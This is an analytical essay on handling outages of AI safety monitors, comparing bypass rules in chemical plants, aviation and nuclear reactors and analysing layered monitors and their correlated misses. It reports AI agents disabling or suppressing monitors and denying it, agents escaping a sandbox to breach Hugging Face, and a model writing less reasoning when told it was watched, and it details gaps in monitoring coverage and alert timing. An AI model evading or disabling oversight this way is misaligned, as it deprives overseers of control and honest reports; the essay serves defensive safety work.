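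The case for failing open also depends on somebody reading the error field. If nobody does, the operator can't know how long the gap lasted and can't claim to have accepted the risk. A customer could deal with this by counting unfiltered answers and switching to refusals once the count passes a limit. Even that would probably not have helped Klymok (2025), whose custom Azure filter had no effect when the model ran through an agent, although a Microsoft moderator said the filter was correctly set up. Sending test prompts through the agent would reveal a gap like that.

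## The case for a time-limited bypass under conditions

A customer who tolerates a fixed number of unfiltered answers and then starts refusing requests is compromising between failing open and failing closed. The service keeps running through a short fault and stops during a long one. A fuller version of this compromise lets the operator bypass a failed monitor if the operator had planned for that failure, another measure does at least part of the monitor's job, someone with authority has approved the bypass, the bypass ends at a fixed time, and there is a record of it. If any of these conditions is not met, the service stops.

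Running for an hour without one check may well add very little risk, but the operator has to show this before the outage, when no customers are complaining. Chemical plants, airlines and nuclear power stations have worked this way for decades, and their rules are more specific than anything AI operators have published about their own monitors.

### Chemical plants

A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, controllers and valves that brings an industrial process to a safe state when something goes wrong, for instance by cutting the feed to a vessel whose pressure is too high. The main international standard for these systems is IEC 61511. Instrumentation Tools, a trade website, defines a bypass in these systems as temporarily disabling a device, whether for testing, maintenance or start-up, or to keep the plant operating safely and reliably.

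Clause 16.2.4 of the standard lets a plant keep running with a bypassed device only if a hazards analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. A neighbouring clause, which Schneider Electric quotes in a document on its Triconex safety products, requires the plant to give operators the procedures to follow before and during a bypass, the steps to take before removing it, and the maximum time it may last. The plant must also review this information regularly. According to Instrumentation Tools, the rules for managing bypasses belong in the safety requirements specification, which engineers write before they build the system.

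Regulators have similar requirements. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule on hazardous chemicals requires employers to correct deficient equipment before using it again, or "in a safe and timely manner" if they take the steps needed to keep operation safe in the meantime. Norway's offshore petroleum rules require companies to decide in advance what they will do when a safety system is overridden or impaired.

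The time limit under IEC 61511 can vary from plant to plant. Its 2003 first edition tied the limit for redundant equipment to the repair time that the designers had assumed when calculating the system's reliability. If the repair took longer, the plant had to move to a safe state. The 2016 edition calls this allowance the maximum permitted repair time.

The risk added by a bypass grows with its length. Suppose a shutdown function fails on one in a hundred of the occasions when the plant needs it. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so bypassing the function for 72 of them adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of failure, nearly doubling it. An eight-hour bypass adds about 0.09 points. If a compensating measure works nine times out of ten, a 72-hour bypass adds only 0.08 points, so the bypass can last roughly ten times as long for the same added risk. An operator that wants a longer bypass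 therefore has to provide a more reliable compensating measure.

The substitute is often a person who watches a separate gauge and closes a valve by hand. Under IEC 61511, the alarm that prompts this person counts as part of the safety system and has to meet that system's requirements. AI operators could use the same rule. If human reviewers stand in for a failed filter and work from a queue of flagged conversations, the software that fills the queue becomes a safety monitor too, and someone has to test it.

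### Airliners

Airliners often fly legally with something broken. For each aircraft type, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes a master minimum equipment list of the items that may be out of order and the conditions for flying without them. Each airline writes its own list, which can be stricter than the master list but not looser, and the FAA approves it. Anything that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work.

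Each entry has a repair category:

- Category A: the period written in the entry itself
- Category B: three consecutive calendar days
- Category C: ten consecutive calendar days
- Category D: 120 consecutive calendar days

The day count for categories B, C and D excludes the day someone records the fault in the aircraft's log. If a pilot logs a Category B fault at 10 a.m. on 26 January, the airline has until midnight at the end of 29 January to repair it. After that, the aircraft can't depart until mechanics fix it. The FAA can authorise an airline to extend the deadlines for B and C items, provided the airline reports each extension within 24 hours, but this authorisation doesn't cover A or D items.

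Under the FAA's usual wording of the entries for the two "black boxes", the cockpit voice recorder may be out of order for up to three days of flying if the flight data recorder works, and vice versa. An AI operator could similarly allow either its filter or its logging to be down briefly if the other works. The flag on Anthropic's contractor platforms switched off both together, which a rule like this would have prohibited.

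The FAA assesses entries in a minimum equipment list mostly one at a time, so before an aircraft leaves with several items broken, the airline has to check that the faults don't interact. Two bypass permissions that are each reasonable may also be dangerous together. For example, an input filter and an output filter could each be allowed a two-hour bypass on the assumption that the other is running.

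The list applies to departures. If an instrument fails in the air, the crew follow the aircraft's flight manual and decide whether to continue or divert. An operator whose monitor fails while agents are at work likewise needs one rule for starting new tasks and another for those already under way.

### Nuclear reactors

US regulations require every reactor licence to include technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor runs. If any of it doesn't work, the plant has to shut down or take the remedial action that the specifications permit. Each action has a deadline, called the completion time (formerly the allowed outage time). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes standard specifications for each main reactor design. The figures here come from the version for Westinghouse reactors, and those for individual plants may differ.

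A typical nuclear plant has two emergency diesel generators per reactor in case it loses grid power, and the time allowed to repair them depends on how much protection is left. If one generator fails, the plant has 72 hours to restore it. Staff must check the grid connections within the first hour and every eight hours after that. Within 24 hours, they must also either establish that the second generator doesn't have the same fault or test it. If both generators are out, the plant has two hours to restore one. A plant that misses either repair deadline has six hours to shut the reactor down and 36 to bring it to a cold state.

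A general clause covers failures that the specifications don't address. Staff must begin preparing for shutdown within one hour and shut down the reactor within seven. An AI operator could treat failures it hadn't planned for the same way, giving staff a few minutes for an orderly shutdown but no time to argue for an exception.

The reactor's automatic shutdown system measures the reactor's power through four channels and shuts the reactor down if at least two of them read too high. If one channel fails, the specifications require staff to place it in its tripped state within 72 hours (six hours in older versions) or shut the reactor down. A tripped channel always counts as reading too high, so a high reading from any one of the other three then shuts the reactor down.

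Suppose each channel independently has a 1% chance of missing a real emergency and a 1% chance of a false alarm. The chances for the whole system would be:

| State of the four channels | Votes needed from working channels | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a false shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All working | 2 of 4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% |
| One failed and ignored | 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
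| One failed and tripped | 1 of 3 | 0.0001% | 3% |

Ignoring the failed channel makes a missed emergency about 75 times as likely. Tripping it makes the system safer than it was with all four working, but false shutdowns become about 50 times as likely, which gives the plant a strong reason to repair the channel soon. The specifications allow staff to bypass the failed channel for up to 12 hours while they test another one, because the test could otherwise shut down the reactor.

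An AI service that blocks a request when two of its four monitors object could likewise count a crashed monitor as an objection, so that one objection from the other three would block the request. In a service with only one monitor, counting a crash as an objection is the same as failing closed. The table's figures depend on monitors making independent errors, but monitors trained on similar data probably miss some of the same things.

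### What the rules have in common

All three industries decide before equipment fails whether they may operate without it. The plant's engineers, the FAA or the NRC can consider a failed part without time pressure and without knowing which flight or production run will depend on their decision. For an AI service, the equivalent would be a short entry for each monitor. The entry for a coding agent's action monitor might allow a two-hour bypass, provided that last month's version of the monitor runs in its place and the agent makes no deployments to live systems. A biological weapons classifier might have no entry, and under the airlines' rule the functions that depend on it would stop when it failed.

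The rules also require specific safeguards beyond general vigilance from staff. The generator rule specifies which connections to check and how often, and the recorder rule depends on one particular device. An AI service's entry could require two reviewers to read every flagged conversation within ten minutes, which an auditor could check. "Increased monitoring" would be too vague, because nobody could tell whether it was happening.

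The time limit starts when someone finds the fault, though in aviation the first day doesn't count. The NRC's older wording also measures from discovery, but newer wording starts the limit when a senior licensed operator determines that the plant no longer meets the requirement. This gives staff time to confirm the fault, but it could also encourage them to delay the decision. An AI operator can avoid this problem by starting the limit at the first error the software automatically records.

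This scheme works less well for silent failures. If an operator discovers that a filter has been approving everything for a month, starting the clock at discovery would allow a full bypass period on top of that month. US nuclear plants get the full repair time in this situation, but they have to report to the NRC that the equipment was out for longer than the specifications permit. For an AI monitor, it would be better to subtract the time the system has already run unscreened, which after a month would leave nothing. The operator could still ask for a bypass, but it would have to make a new case, with at least a sample of the unscreened traffic as evidence.

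When the time limit expires, the aircraft stays on the ground and the reactor shuts down, and nobody has to prove that the next hour would be dangerous. Software can enforce a time limit more reliably than a logbook can. If the bypass is a configuration entry with an end time, and the service refuses unscreened requests after that time, the bypass ends unless someone deliberately extends it. Repeated extensions can still make the bypass permanent, so the software should also limit their number.

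### The nearest practice in AI

OpenAI's 30-minute rule sets a time limit and makes stopping the default. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring behind it. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of generated text) and pass possible concerns to slower automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff have a further 30 minutes after it is issued to rule out a false alarm.

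An agent could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble without anyone breaking the rule. That is shorter than the 72 hours allowed for a diesel generator, but an agent can take hundreds of actions in an hour. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as a model called Sol. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI believed might have critical hacking abilities, the monitoring requirement covers all use with tools.

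OpenAI's published rule covers a working monitor that has raised an alarm, whereas a bypass involves a monitor that can't raise one. An operator could easily extend the rule by treating the loss of a monitor as an alert and pausing the work unless staff can show within 30 minutes that a planned substitute is running. The published rule still falls short of older industries' practice because it doesn't specify any restriction on the agent while staff investigate. The operator could at least cut off the agent's network access for the half hour, which would disrupt little work if the alarm turned out to be false.

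OpenAI restricted network access in this way after a longer stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September 2026, after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and resumed it on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. Disconnecting them was a compensating safeguard that was easy to name and check, and it addressed the fault directly.

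*Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) proposes a design for language models that is closer to the technical specifications. It divides a model's knowledge into subject areas and gives each request specific rights over them. A "read" right lets the model reproduce information from one area, a "synthesise" right lets it create something new there, and a "cross" right lets it combine areas. If a non-critical component fails, such as the one that learns from past attacks, the system can enter a "degraded-safe mode", which might allow only reading until the component is back. If the component that assigns the rights fails, the system refuses every request. The part that screens images and other files also blocks a request if it can't write to its log.

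Sorting components by how much the system depends on them is sensible, and so is refusing to run without a log. But *Countermind* is a conceptual design, and its results tables hold expected outcomes because nobody has run the tests. Its central mechanism requires engineers to find clean boundaries between subjects inside a model, which Schwarz acknowledges is an unsolved research problem. "Read" may also be the wrong permission to keep. Reading is usually safe for a coding agent, but a person who wants a dangerous recipe may need only an accurate copy of it. The degraded mode also has no expiry, since it lasts until the repair.

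An operator can get most of the benefit by restricting the agent's tools, without touching the model's internals. When the action monitor fails, the agent could still be allowed to search and draft, but not to send, delete or pay. Claude Code already does something close to this during a classifier outage. This approach would still need a time limit, because even a restricted agent can spend a week producing drafts that people later use without checking.

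### Testing before the return to service

A bypass should end when the monitor works again, and an engineer may believe the repair is complete before then. The nuclear specifications let staff return equipment to service under controlled conditions solely to test it, since some faults only show up when the equipment is running. For an AI monitor, this would mean sending it live traffic while the compensating safeguard still makes the decisions. Engineers can compare the monitor's verdicts with those it gave on stored traffic from before the fault, and return control to it once the verdicts match.

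In July 2026, OpenAI described a test of this sort for the long-task model whose internal use it had paused. It recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had taken unwanted actions and ran the model through them again with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

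Replaying real failures is a good test because it uses situations in which the system has already failed. But OpenAI cautions that the model didn't necessarily attempt the same unwanted action the second time, since its behaviour varies and the reconstructions were imperfect. A replay in which nothing goes wrong may therefore show only that the model did something else. The severity ratings may also be misleading. In one "low-severity" miss, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but the command timed out before it ran. If the miss was rated low because it did no damage, the rating counts a lucky timeout in the safeguards' favour.

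The size of the test also matters. If a monitor passes 20 independent tests without a miss, the operator can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 14% of such cases. Getting that figure below 5% takes 59 tests without a miss, and getting it below 1% takes 299. Running 299 prompts through a text classifier takes a few minutes, but running 299 tests on an agent whose tasks last hours would be a substantial project, which probably explains why OpenAI used a small set. Given the remaining uncertainty, it is reasonable to restore access to a few people first.

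*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that OpenAI based this decision on a standard that nobody had formalised. The criticism is fair on that point, because OpenAI described what it tested but not what result would have kept the model offline. The post points to a scheme by Alaga and Schuett that sets one threshold for stopping and a higher one for resuming. For example, an operator might withdraw a monitor when it catches less than 95% of test cases and restore it only at 98%. With a single threshold of 95%, a monitor whose true catch rate is 95% would go in and out of service by chance as test results varied. As the post notes, the scheme still doesn't define what counts as adequate for each capability, so someone has to choose figures such as the 98%.

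After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI restored its research work in stages. It had paused research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon reopened a more limited and secure way to run code, then considered each job individually. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. Safety and alignment work had priority for the move to the new environments. Restoring work in stages makes it easier to tell which part of a system caused a new problem.

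### Where the comparison with equipment fails

Under the NRC's guidance on outage times, the added risk of one outage is the increase in the rate of core damage while the equipment is out of service, multiplied by the length of the outage. The guidance treats an added risk of up to one in a million as small. If a failed pump raises a plant's rate from 1 in 100,000 per year to 5 in 100,000, the plant reaches that limit after about nine days.

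The formula needs two rates, which the nuclear industry can estimate from decades of failure data on pumps and valves. AI operators have comparable data for accidents. If an action monitor stops three destructive commands a week, an average of roughly 0.4 will get through per day without it, and the operator can use that figure to set a time limit for the bypass.

Deliberate misuse can rise while a filter is down, whereas the pressure in a vessel doesn't rise because a sensor is under repair. Suppose a filter normally blocks two harmful requests an hour. A six-hour bypass would let through 12 at that rate. But if people find out after three hours and start sending 50 an hour, the total is 156, with 150 of them in the last three hours. The operator needs a time limit shorter than outsiders would take to notice the bypass, but it can only guess how long that is.

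Industrial safety systems are sometimes attacked too. In 2017, attackers planted malware in the Triconex safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The attack was discovered because controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, which supports failing closed. But such attacks are rare enough that the time limits in these industries are still based mainly on random failures, whereas a public AI service has to expect people to test its filters every day.

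AI models also change faster than aircraft. An FAA master list covers one aircraft type, which may fly for 30 years, whereas an AI company may replace a model within months. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as a goal to work towards. It describes matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power as difficult, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has seen before. Tests that justify a two-hour bypass for one model are weak evidence that the same bypass is safe for its successor, so each entry in an AI operator's list should name the model and monitor versions it covers and lapse when either changes.

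These differences undermine the calculated time limit more than the other conditions. Deciding in advance matters more when attackers can cause the outage, because they may be able to provoke an improvised response. A named compensating safeguard is still necessary, but the operator has to test it with hostile requests as well as ordinary ones. Expiry also matters more, because a bypass becomes more dangerous the longer outsiders have to find it. The operator has to use judgement to set the length of the bypass. For monitors that mainly catch accidents, the operator can start from the block rate and allow hours. For those that mainly stop deliberate misuse, a few minutes is easier to defend. If a single successful misuse could be catastrophic, the operator should allow no bypass unless the substitute safeguard has passed the same tests as the original monitor.

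## Whether the remaining safeguards cover the gap

When one monitor fails, an AI service usually has others still running, along with the model's own refusals and perhaps human reviewers. Some of these may not cover the gap, though the operator will be tempted to count them all. For example, a hate-speech filter can work perfectly throughout an outage of the biological weapons classifier and catch nothing that the classifier would have caught.

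An existing safeguard can stand in for a failed monitor if it meets five conditions:

- It addresses the same harm.
- It covers the same traffic.
- It can act before the harm occurs.
- Someone has confirmed that it is working now.
- It doesn't share the weakness that disabled the monitor.

A monitor that suits the traffic may not be running on it, so coverage is easy to misjudge. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had focused especially on internal use of its most capable models and on their reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, where Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports that the company's misbehaviour monitors were not active. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that, even for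 internal agents, outside assessors estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

How quickly a substitute must act depends on the harm. An alert after 15 minutes may be soon enough to stop an agent that needs hours to break into another company's systems, but it comes too late for a dangerous chatbot answer, which the user will already have read.

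A safeguard can also appear to be running while protecting nobody. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an AI agent at OpenAI that suppressed a monitor's alerts during ordinary engineering work. The monitor kept recording findings, but no human received them. In another case, an agent removed a monitor and then denied it when the user asked, so asking the agent that maintains the system is not enough. Before relying on a substitute, the operator should send a harmful test request along the route that live traffic takes and check that it is blocked or alerts somebody on duty.

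### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Ten harmful requests reach a service each hour. The main filter misses 5% of them and a second filter misses 20%. The number that get past both depends on whether the filters miss the same requests:

| | Both filters running | Main filter down |
|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 0.1 an hour | 2 an hour |
| The second filter misses everything the main one misses | 0.5 an hour | 2 an hour |

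If the two filters' misses are independent, the second filter lets through a fifth of the 0.5 requests an hour that the main one misses. Losing the main filter then raises the number getting through twentyfold, from 0.1 to 2 an hour. If the second filter misses everything the main one misses, it adds nothing in normal operation, and losing the main filter raises the number only fourfold, from 0.5 to 2 an hour.

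During the outage, the two services are equally dangerous. The twentyfold rise is larger only because it happens in the service that is five times safer on a normal day. The ratio is therefore a poor basis for deciding on a bypass. The operator has to decide whether two harmful requests an hour are tolerable for as long as the gap is likely to last.

The example also shows that the best filter to add to a working one isn't necessarily the best replacement if that one fails. An operator could therefore discard a good substitute. With complete overlap, the second filter catches nothing that the main one misses, so it looks redundant in the logs and somebody may propose removing it to save money. Yet it would stop eight out of ten harmful requests if the main filter went down.

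The 20% figure can also be misleading if it comes from logs. If the second filter runs after the main one, the only harmful requests it normally receives are the few that the main one missed, which are probably harder to detect than average. Its results on those requests are weak evidence of how it would handle the other 9.5 an hour. The operator can measure this by running the second filter on stored requests that the main filter blocked.

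### Common-cause failure

The figure of two an hour assumes the second filter is working. A common-cause failure is one fault or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. If both filters depend on the same login service and that service goes down, all ten harmful requests get through.

Reliability engineers often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model. It divides a component's failures into those that affect only that component and those whose cause also disables its backup. The second group's share of all failures is called β. If each component is down for a fraction q of the time, both are down together for a fraction of about

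βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers independent failures that happen to overlap. If β is 10%, two monitors that each work 99.9% of the time would be down together for about 53 minutes a year, nearly all of it from shared causes. If all their failures were independent, they would be down together for about 32 seconds a year.

If the main filter is down and β is 10%, there is roughly a 10% chance that the second filter is down too, compared with 0.1% if the failures were independent. The expected number of harmful requests getting through is then 2.8 an hour (a 90% chance of 2 an hour and a 10% chance of 10). An operator considering a bypass doesn't have to rely on this average, because a test request will show within a minute whether the second filter is up.

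The test can't show whether the second monitor will stay up, so the operator also needs to know what it shares with the main one. Few AI operators have enough failure records to estimate β, but they can list in advance what each monitor depends on, such as the cloud region, the routing code and the underlying model. If the main monitor has just failed because of something on both lists, the operator should treat the second as failed too until engineers have confirmed that it hasn't.

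### How far monitors' errors overlap

Two monitors can also miss the same requests, even when both work properly. The outage in the worked example leaves only one filter running, but suppose the service had a third that also missed 20% of harmful requests. With the main filter down, the remaining two would let through 0.4 harmful requests an hour if their misses were independent, and 2 if they missed exactly the same requests.

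The usual argument for layers of protection depends on the layers failing independently, or nearly so. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together only one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten, as often as a single technique, if they all fail in the same circumstances.

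Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap for monitors that check an agent's actions before they run. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One monitor was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text. The other four were "judges", general-purpose chat models that read the action and give a verdict.

Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. When one of them missed an action, the other missed it too about half the time. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

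Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. The formula is ln P ÷ ln g, where P is the share of harmful actions that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 gives about 1.3, so the second judge was worth roughly a third of a layer. The results below treat an action that a monitor refers to a human as a miss:

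| Monitors | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Three judges from one company | 1.46 |
| Four judges | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 |

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. A judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek together provided 1.26 layers of protection. An operator left with two chat-model judges after the main monitor fails should therefore expect much less than two layers of protection.

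The rules were the better addition to a judge, but they could be a poor replacement for one. They missed 53% of 87 harmful actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which they were not written for. An extra pack of cloud rules caught 17 more of these actions, but the four judges had already caught all 17, so Yang gives the pack no credit for improving the full set of monitors. Like the redundant second filter in the worked example, though, the pack would help if the judges went down, cutting the rules' miss rate on those actions from 53% to 33%.

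The evidence that rules and judges are nearly independent calls for some caution. The project behind the rules had tuned them on one of the three collections of test actions and patched them after failures on another. On a set of risky commands from a different team, the rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. None of the tests included an attacker who adapted to the monitors.

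Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) did include such an attacker in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They put seven safeguards around a small open model and ran automated attacks based on 100 harmful requests. With no safeguards, one kind of attack succeeded 74% of the time. A separate classifier that judged prompts and answers cut this to 3%. Another safeguard cut it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference. A service with these seven safeguards would therefore depend almost entirely on the classifier. Even with the classifier, a second kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time, using a thirtieth of the computation.

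One of the five weak safeguards was a probe of the model's internal activity. It distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but it blocked none of the prompts the attack produced. An operator who tested it only with ordinary prompts would have thought it a good substitute.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also give the formula that connects correlation to joint misses. For two safeguards with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share that both miss is

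p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With the worked example's miss rates of 5% and 20%, complete overlap corresponds to a ρ of only 0.46, because the correlation can't reach 1 when the rates differ. A supplier could truthfully describe that as a moderate correlation.

It is unclear why the errors overlap, but some harmful requests may be harder for any monitor to recognise. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's data, differences in how difficult the requests were explained 71% of the association between safeguards other than the main classifier. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges range from 32% to 62%, depending on how one measures difficulty and counts a miss. If difficulty is the main cause, changing suppliers won't remove the overlap, which would fit the DeepSeek result. Better monitors may not remove it either, since *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*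 (2026) finds that monitors' errors converge as the monitors become competent enough to deploy. Operators are better off measuring what a particular combination of safeguards catches than relying on how different the safeguards look.

Operators also have to know which model they are measuring. Yang requested a specific model version for one judge, but the provider's system used a different version for 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was a field that recorded which model answered. An operator that rents its substitute monitor should check that field, because its test results may apply to a different version.

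### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI described its own layered monitoring on 29 October 2026. The system looks for misbehaviour by the company's agents, such as deception or unauthorised access, and spends little computing power on the first check and more on later ones. NDTV Profit and Diario TI explain the layers as follows:

| Layer | What it examines | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0: probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Monitored traffic other than frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal Codex use |
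| 1: reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | What the probes flag, a random 5% of what they don't, and the traffic that skips them |
| 2: investigating agents | The agent's wider history, with the ability to run code in a closed environment | What the reviewing model flags |
| 3: further investigation | Network logs, system records and past incidents, compared with the agent's transcript | Flagged cases from sensitive work |

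Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and "frontier" refers to the company's most capable models.

A case that the reviewing model clears doesn't go on to the investigators, so the later of the four layers mainly remove false alarms rather than add chances to catch a problem. If three layers in a row each recognised 90% of real problems, independently of one another, only 73% of problems would reach a person. If the same three each checked all the traffic and any of them could raise the alarm, they would catch 99.9%. According to *AI safety at the frontier*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published similar sequential designs, which run low-compute probes on all traffic and a more compute-intensive classifier only on flagged cases. If the probes in such a system stop flagging cases, the classifier can't substitute for them because it has nothing to examine.

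OpenAI's random 5% sample partly deals with this. The company is still assessing whether its probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it sends the reviewing model some of the traffic they passed. If the probes failed silently, each piece of misbehaviour would have a 1 in 20 chance of review. If OpenAI samples each piece independently, it would take 14 pieces to give a better than even chance of reviewing at least one, and 45 to give a 90% chance. The sample is therefore a reasonable way to discover that the probes have failed, but a poor replacement for them because most misbehaviour would go unreviewed.

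Raising the sample to 100% would be a better replacement, if the reviewing model could handle up to 20 times as much unflagged traffic. Frontier training runs and internal Codex use already go straight to the reviewing model, so losing the probes would not affect them. Losing the reviewing model would be much more serious, because traffic from those two sources would then have no first check and investigators would receive nothing from it.

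The reviewing model and the investigators may also share a weakness, because both rely on the reasoning the agent writes down as it works. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that OpenAI found this reasoning much less useful for monitoring GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models. In one evaluation, telling the model that a monitor was present could make it write much less. *Astra is hard to monitor* adds that Astra can do more without writing down any reasoning. Such a change in the agent could weaken both layers at once, even if neither has a fault.

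Network logs are a more promising substitute because they record connections regardless of what the agent writes. But in the published design, the comparison with logs comes after the investigators, so it can't catch a case that the reviewing model has cleared. An operator that wanted to use the logs as a backup would have to analyse them separately, and OpenAI may well do so for security reasons unrelated to this system.

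OpenAI tested the expanded monitoring by replaying recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their closed environment and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. According to the Tribune, OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to intervene before the models could reach outside services.

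The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also expanded the system after studying this incident, so catching it again is an easier test than catching a new incident. OpenAI's article gives no detection rates. Better evidence comes from the live training run in September, when the monitors detected a model's unexpected internet access within 15 minutes.

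Someone also has to receive an alert in time to act on it. According to Diario TI, false alarms are frequent enough that OpenAI lets only frontier training runs page staff at any hour. Alerts from other traffic page staff during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex use. The Hugging Face incident began in an evaluation, so under these rules an alert at seven on a Friday evening could wait until nine on Monday morning. That 62-hour wait would be longer than the 30-hour lead from the replay. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would do so whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Until that safeguard covers evaluations, the case that the monitoring meets the timing condition is weaker at weekends than on weekdays.

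Review can also come too late during a long task. For frontier training and Codex, the reviewing model checks the agent at the end of each turn, or when the agent summarises earlier work to free up memory. An agent can do a lot in one turn. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would be frequent enough to catch a slow break-in but not to stop an agent from deleting a database.

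### The model's own refusals

The model's refusals meet some of the five conditions automatically. They apply to all traffic that reaches the model, they act before it answers, and they are available whenever the model is running. Whether they address the same harm depends on where the harm comes from.

When customers misuse the system, the model's refusals usually cover part of the gap. They work best on plainly worded requests, which the failed filter would also have caught easily. The harder requests are worded to get the model to break its rules, and they are a large part of the reason for having a filter. Models differ greatly in how well they resist such requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their tests on a model with stronger safety training, the attack succeeded too rarely for them to measure the overlap precisely.

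An operator can test how well the model's own refusals would replace the filter by taking requests that the filter blocked in the past, giving them to the model in a closed environment without the filter, and counting how many it refuses. If the model refuses nine out of ten, its miss rate on those requests is about 10%. The operator should repeat the test for each new version of the model.

Published refusal rates are not a reliable measure of the remaining safeguards, because some include the monitor's contribution. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 and o4-mini models declined to answer 98.7% of risky prompts about biology. Liberal.gr's *OpenAI* explains that this figure came from a test simulating a monitor that tells the models when to refuse, so it does not apply when the monitor is down. The test also left out users who try a different prompt after being blocked, so OpenAI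 said it would continue to rely partly on human monitoring.

Refusals are a much weaker substitute for an action monitor when the harm comes from the agent's own initiative, because the model that decided to delete a database would also have to be the one that refuses. The monitor is there to catch the model's bad judgement, so that same judgement can't replace it. According to Help Net Security, the agents in the two OpenAI cases considered whether to leave the monitor on and then disabled it, even though one had instructions never to do so.

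### Human reviewers

Human reviewers can recognise unfamiliar problems and are unlikely to make all the same mistakes as a classifier, but there are seldom enough of them. If a service receives 20,000 requests an hour and a careful reviewer can read 60, reading everything would take about 333 reviewers. If another filter flags 1% of the traffic, four reviewers could handle the 200 flagged requests an hour, but they would miss whatever that filter misses.

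Agents' work takes longer to read. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) says that manual monitoring of agents "almost certainly won't scale", and gives the example of reviewing more than 10,000 lines of complex code. A reviewer with five minutes for such a task can check little more than the agent's own account of what it did. People also get used to approving things, as Claude Code's users did when they accepted 93% of its permission prompts.

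An automated monitor that refers some actions to humans can miss more harmful actions when no reviewers are available. One of the four judges in Yang's test referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. If referrals count as caught, that judge missed only 1.4% of harmful actions and was the most accurate of the four. If nobody reviews them and the actions go ahead, it missed 9.8%. An operator relying on such a monitor at night, with no reviewers on duty, would face about seven times the daytime miss rate.

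Customers also can't assume that people at the model's developer are watching. OpenAI runs a version of its monitoring on some outside use of its most capable models, but NDTV Profit reports that this version doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's reviewers. The monitoring can pause a conversation where the product supports this, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. A customer that hasn't set up those alerts may have no human review.

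With too few reviewers, review comes too late. If the system flags 200 requests an hour and two reviewers together clear 120, 240 requests are waiting after three hours, and a new one waits two hours for a decision. The delay mostly annoys users if the service withholds each flagged answer until someone has read it. If the service releases answers first, reviewers can only record harm that has already happened. An operator with two reviewers should therefore cut traffic to about 12,000 requests an hour, the most they can keep up with, or close the functions that produce most of the flags.

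## Weighing harm during the gap against harm from stopping

The remaining safeguards rarely cover the whole gap, so an operator considering a bypass has to compare the harm that will get through with the harm of turning users away. The added harm of keeping the service running is the product of four quantities:

added harm = harmful requests per hour × rise in the miss rate × harm per successful request × exposure time

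The invented example assumes that ten harmful requests arrive each hour and that the filters' misses are independent. Losing the main filter raises the miss rate from 1% to 20%, so on average 1.9 more harmful requests get through each hour, or 7.6 over a four-hour repair.

Stopping the service for the same four hours also does harm:

harm of stopping = harmless requests per hour × harm per refused request × length of the stop

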